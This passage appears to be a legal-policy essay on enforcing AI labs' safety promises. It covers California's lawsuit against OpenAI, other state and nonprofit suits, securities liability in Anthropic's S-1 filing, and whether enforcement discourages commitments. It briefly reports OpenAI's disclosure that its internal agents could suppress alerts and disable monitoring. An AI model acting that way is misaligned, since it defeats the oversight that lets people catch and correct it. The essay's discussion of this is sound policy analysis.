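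OpenAI disputes this account. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single OpenAI out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with misbehaving models. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes a company statement that lists a technical report, a separate independent report, stronger safeguards and notices to the organisations affected.

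These measures may persuade a judge that OpenAI doesn't need a strict order now, but they don't rebut the claim about what it told the public before July. Pointing out that other companies have the same problem is also a weak defense, unless OpenAI had told the public about the problem.

Some of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own disclosures. Boone reports that Bonta cited the company's October announcement that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company that expects its disclosures to be used against it has a reason to publish less. But keeping quiet is also risky, because if the facts come out, the concealment can make the company's earlier reassurances look worse.

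California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay back money and give up profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. At that rate, 40,000 violations by one defendant would cost it $100 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations of this law and a related one. It is much less clear how a judge would count violations when a company misleads the whole public about its laboratory.

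Other states have brought similar cases. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, mainly claiming that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave some users dangerous advice, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026). The news site Tokenfeed reports that Florida also accuses OpenAI of giving safety work 1% to 2% of its computing power instead of the 20% it had signalled. If a court considers that accusation, OpenAI may have to explain which reading of its Superalignment promise it meant.

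The requests in these cases differ. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a comparison on LessWrong, found that California had been vague about the changes it wanted. Some other states have gone as far as asking for a halt to further evaluation or development of new models until third parties have verified adequate safeguards. Such an order would be stricter than any promise to pause that OpenAI has made. One reader replied that California's case would probably move too slowly to have any effect unless the state asked for an emergency order.

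Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want court orders because private plaintiffs can't collect the $2,500 penalties. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings about the danger and argues that they have no realistic plan to prevent it. This is nearly the opposite of California's approach of alleging that the danger was hidden. One of the quotations comes from a document Anthropic filed for investors the week of the lawsuit, which warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

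A promise can also become binding as part of a deal with the government. When California's attorney general cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed an agreement that included security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). One commitment was to have an internal committee review each model's safety and security. Breaking such agreements can be expensive. Facebook settled federal charges in 2012 that it had broken its privacy promises, then paid $5 billion in 2019 over allegations that it had violated the resulting order.

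### What changes when investors are the audience

American courts usually dismiss investors' claims based on a company's vague praise of its own conduct, which they call "puffery," because no reasonable investor would rely on it. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a health insurer had told investors that it had policies for complying with the law and devoted significant resources to them. Regulators then found serious failures, but a federal appeals court rejected the shareholders' case because the statements were too generic.

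Specific claims about safety are riskier. Massey Energy, a coal company, published injury rates for its mines and stressed its commitment to safety. After an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders alleged that the published rates were false. A federal judge refused to dismiss their case, and Massey's new owner later settled it for $265 million. A company that publishes a success criterion is more like Massey than Cigna, because it has given investors a claim they can check.

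A 1995 law generally protects a public company from private lawsuits over a forecast that turns out wrong if the company identified the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It also protects the company if investors can't prove that it knew the forecast was false. A dated goal such as OpenAI's research intern would often qualify if a listed company announced it with that label and those warnings. But the law doesn't protect statements a company makes in connection with its first sale of shares to the public. For those, the company has to rely on an older doctrine that lets judges excuse a forecast if specific warnings came with it.

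Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, the main part of a registration document called an S-1, is an unusual place to discuss a safety threshold. If the prospectus is materially false or misleading when the shares go on sale, buyers who can trace their shares to the offering can sue without proving that Anthropic meant to mislead them. Suppose a company sells 100 million shares at $100 and they fall to $70 after investors learn that a safety claim was false. If the company proves that $20 of the fall had other causes, it still owes $10 a share, or $1 billion in total. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so it would take at least a thousand violations to reach that amount.

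Anthropic protected itself with many warnings in its IPO filing. The risks fill 93 pages (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted about 69,800 words of risk factors, more than four times as many as in Meta's filing. They include the possibility that Anthropic's own technology poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

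Warning investors about a risk offers little protection if the event has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, partly because the company had described security failures as a future risk after discovering one. The same principle may help explain why Anthropic took only about two weeks to replace the warning in its prospectus about AI speeding up research with an announcement that it had met its threshold. Investors got that announcement before any full safety report covered it.

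The announcement combines a judgement about the present with expectations about future models. The Supreme Court said in *Omnicare* (2015) that even an honest opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. It gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is legal without having consulted a lawyer. If Anthropic's researchers had strong evidence against the threshold finding and the prospectus omitted it, investors might have a similar complaint.

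Securities law protects investors' money, though, which limits its use for safety. Investors may see AI that speeds up research as good news, so the law is most useful here for stopping a company from exaggerating the speedup. If a company makes money by quietly breaking a safety promise, its shareholders have no loss to recover until someone finds out and the share price falls.

A company can also create legal risk by understating how much it will sacrifice for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was understating the sacrifices it was willing to make. He took the October filing to mean that it would accept embedded evaluators but leave the rest of its plan for slowing AI development to the industry as a whole. A month later, it delayed training its next model by six weeks on its own. That delay is unlikely to ruin investors, but a company that might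 pause for a year would be wise to tell them before selling them shares.

### Does enforcement teach companies to promise less?

A company that can be fined for breaking its promises can protect itself by making fewer of them. In the earlier model of a public test, a careful company with a 10% chance of failing gained 7 on average. If a court could add a fine of 80 for failure, the company would lose 1 on average, so it would make no promise.

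Research on company forecasts gives the objection some support. The 1995 law was a response to complaints that fear of lawsuits kept companies silent. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson, 2001) found that more high-technology companies published forecasts once the law protected them, with no sign that the forecasts had become less accurate. The technology boom at the time may account for some of the increase. But *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk, 2009) also found that companies tended to disclose less after shareholders had sued them.

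Anthropic already separates what the law requires from what it hopes to do. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework covering how it assesses and limits the risks from hacking, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It said the RSP would remain its voluntary policy and could go beyond the law or differ from it. Anthropic lists its more ambitious goals in the Roadmap and describes them there as "not hard commitments".

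The separation between the RSP and Anthropic's SB 53 framework may not be as secure as it looks. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and much of the RSP fits that description. The attorney general could argue that a company must comply with every document that fits, and Anthropic could answer that the law covers only the single framework a company publishes to comply with it. No court has settled the question. If California won, Anthropic would have a strong reason to remove any commitment that is difficult to meet from the RSP.

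The timing also suggests that SB 53 may have influenced Anthropic, which withdrew its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect. Competition explains the withdrawal at least as well, and the company had already widened the exceptions to its promise in 2024, before the law existed. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much its lawyers influenced the decision.

However, regulation seems to have led OpenAI to promise more than it had chosen to promise on its own. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four risks that the EU's code of practice requires every signatory to assess. Its Preparedness Framework does not track two of them, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of skipping the loss-of-control assessment only because OpenAI had promised that assessment in writing.

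The best reply to the objection that enforcement will lead companies to promise less is that the law can set a minimum. SB 53 sets a low one, because it specifies what subjects a company's framework must cover but almost nothing about how strict it must be. The EU's minimum is higher, since its duty to reduce systemic risks applies even to a company that has promised nothing. A common minimum also weakens the excuse that a careful company would fall behind careless rivals, at least among companies the law covers.

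Legal minimums also have problems. Legislators can't easily write standards for abilities that no model yet has, and they may be slow to raise a standard that has become too low. A company may also treat the legal minimum as all it needs to do. Voluntary goals above the minimum remain useful, but they would need some legal protection to last.

The law on forecasts suggests one approach. For a short list of dangers, a legislature could require every large developer to state what it will measure, what result it must reach and who will judge the result, and fine it for failing to meet those terms. For more ambitious goals, the legislature could exempt a company from fines for missing a goal if it had a reasonable basis for the goal and reported the result on time. The company would still face a penalty for hiding a miss or lying about it. SB 53 already does part of this by making an exception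 for reasonable statements made in good faith, but it doesn't require companies to report the results of their voluntary goals.
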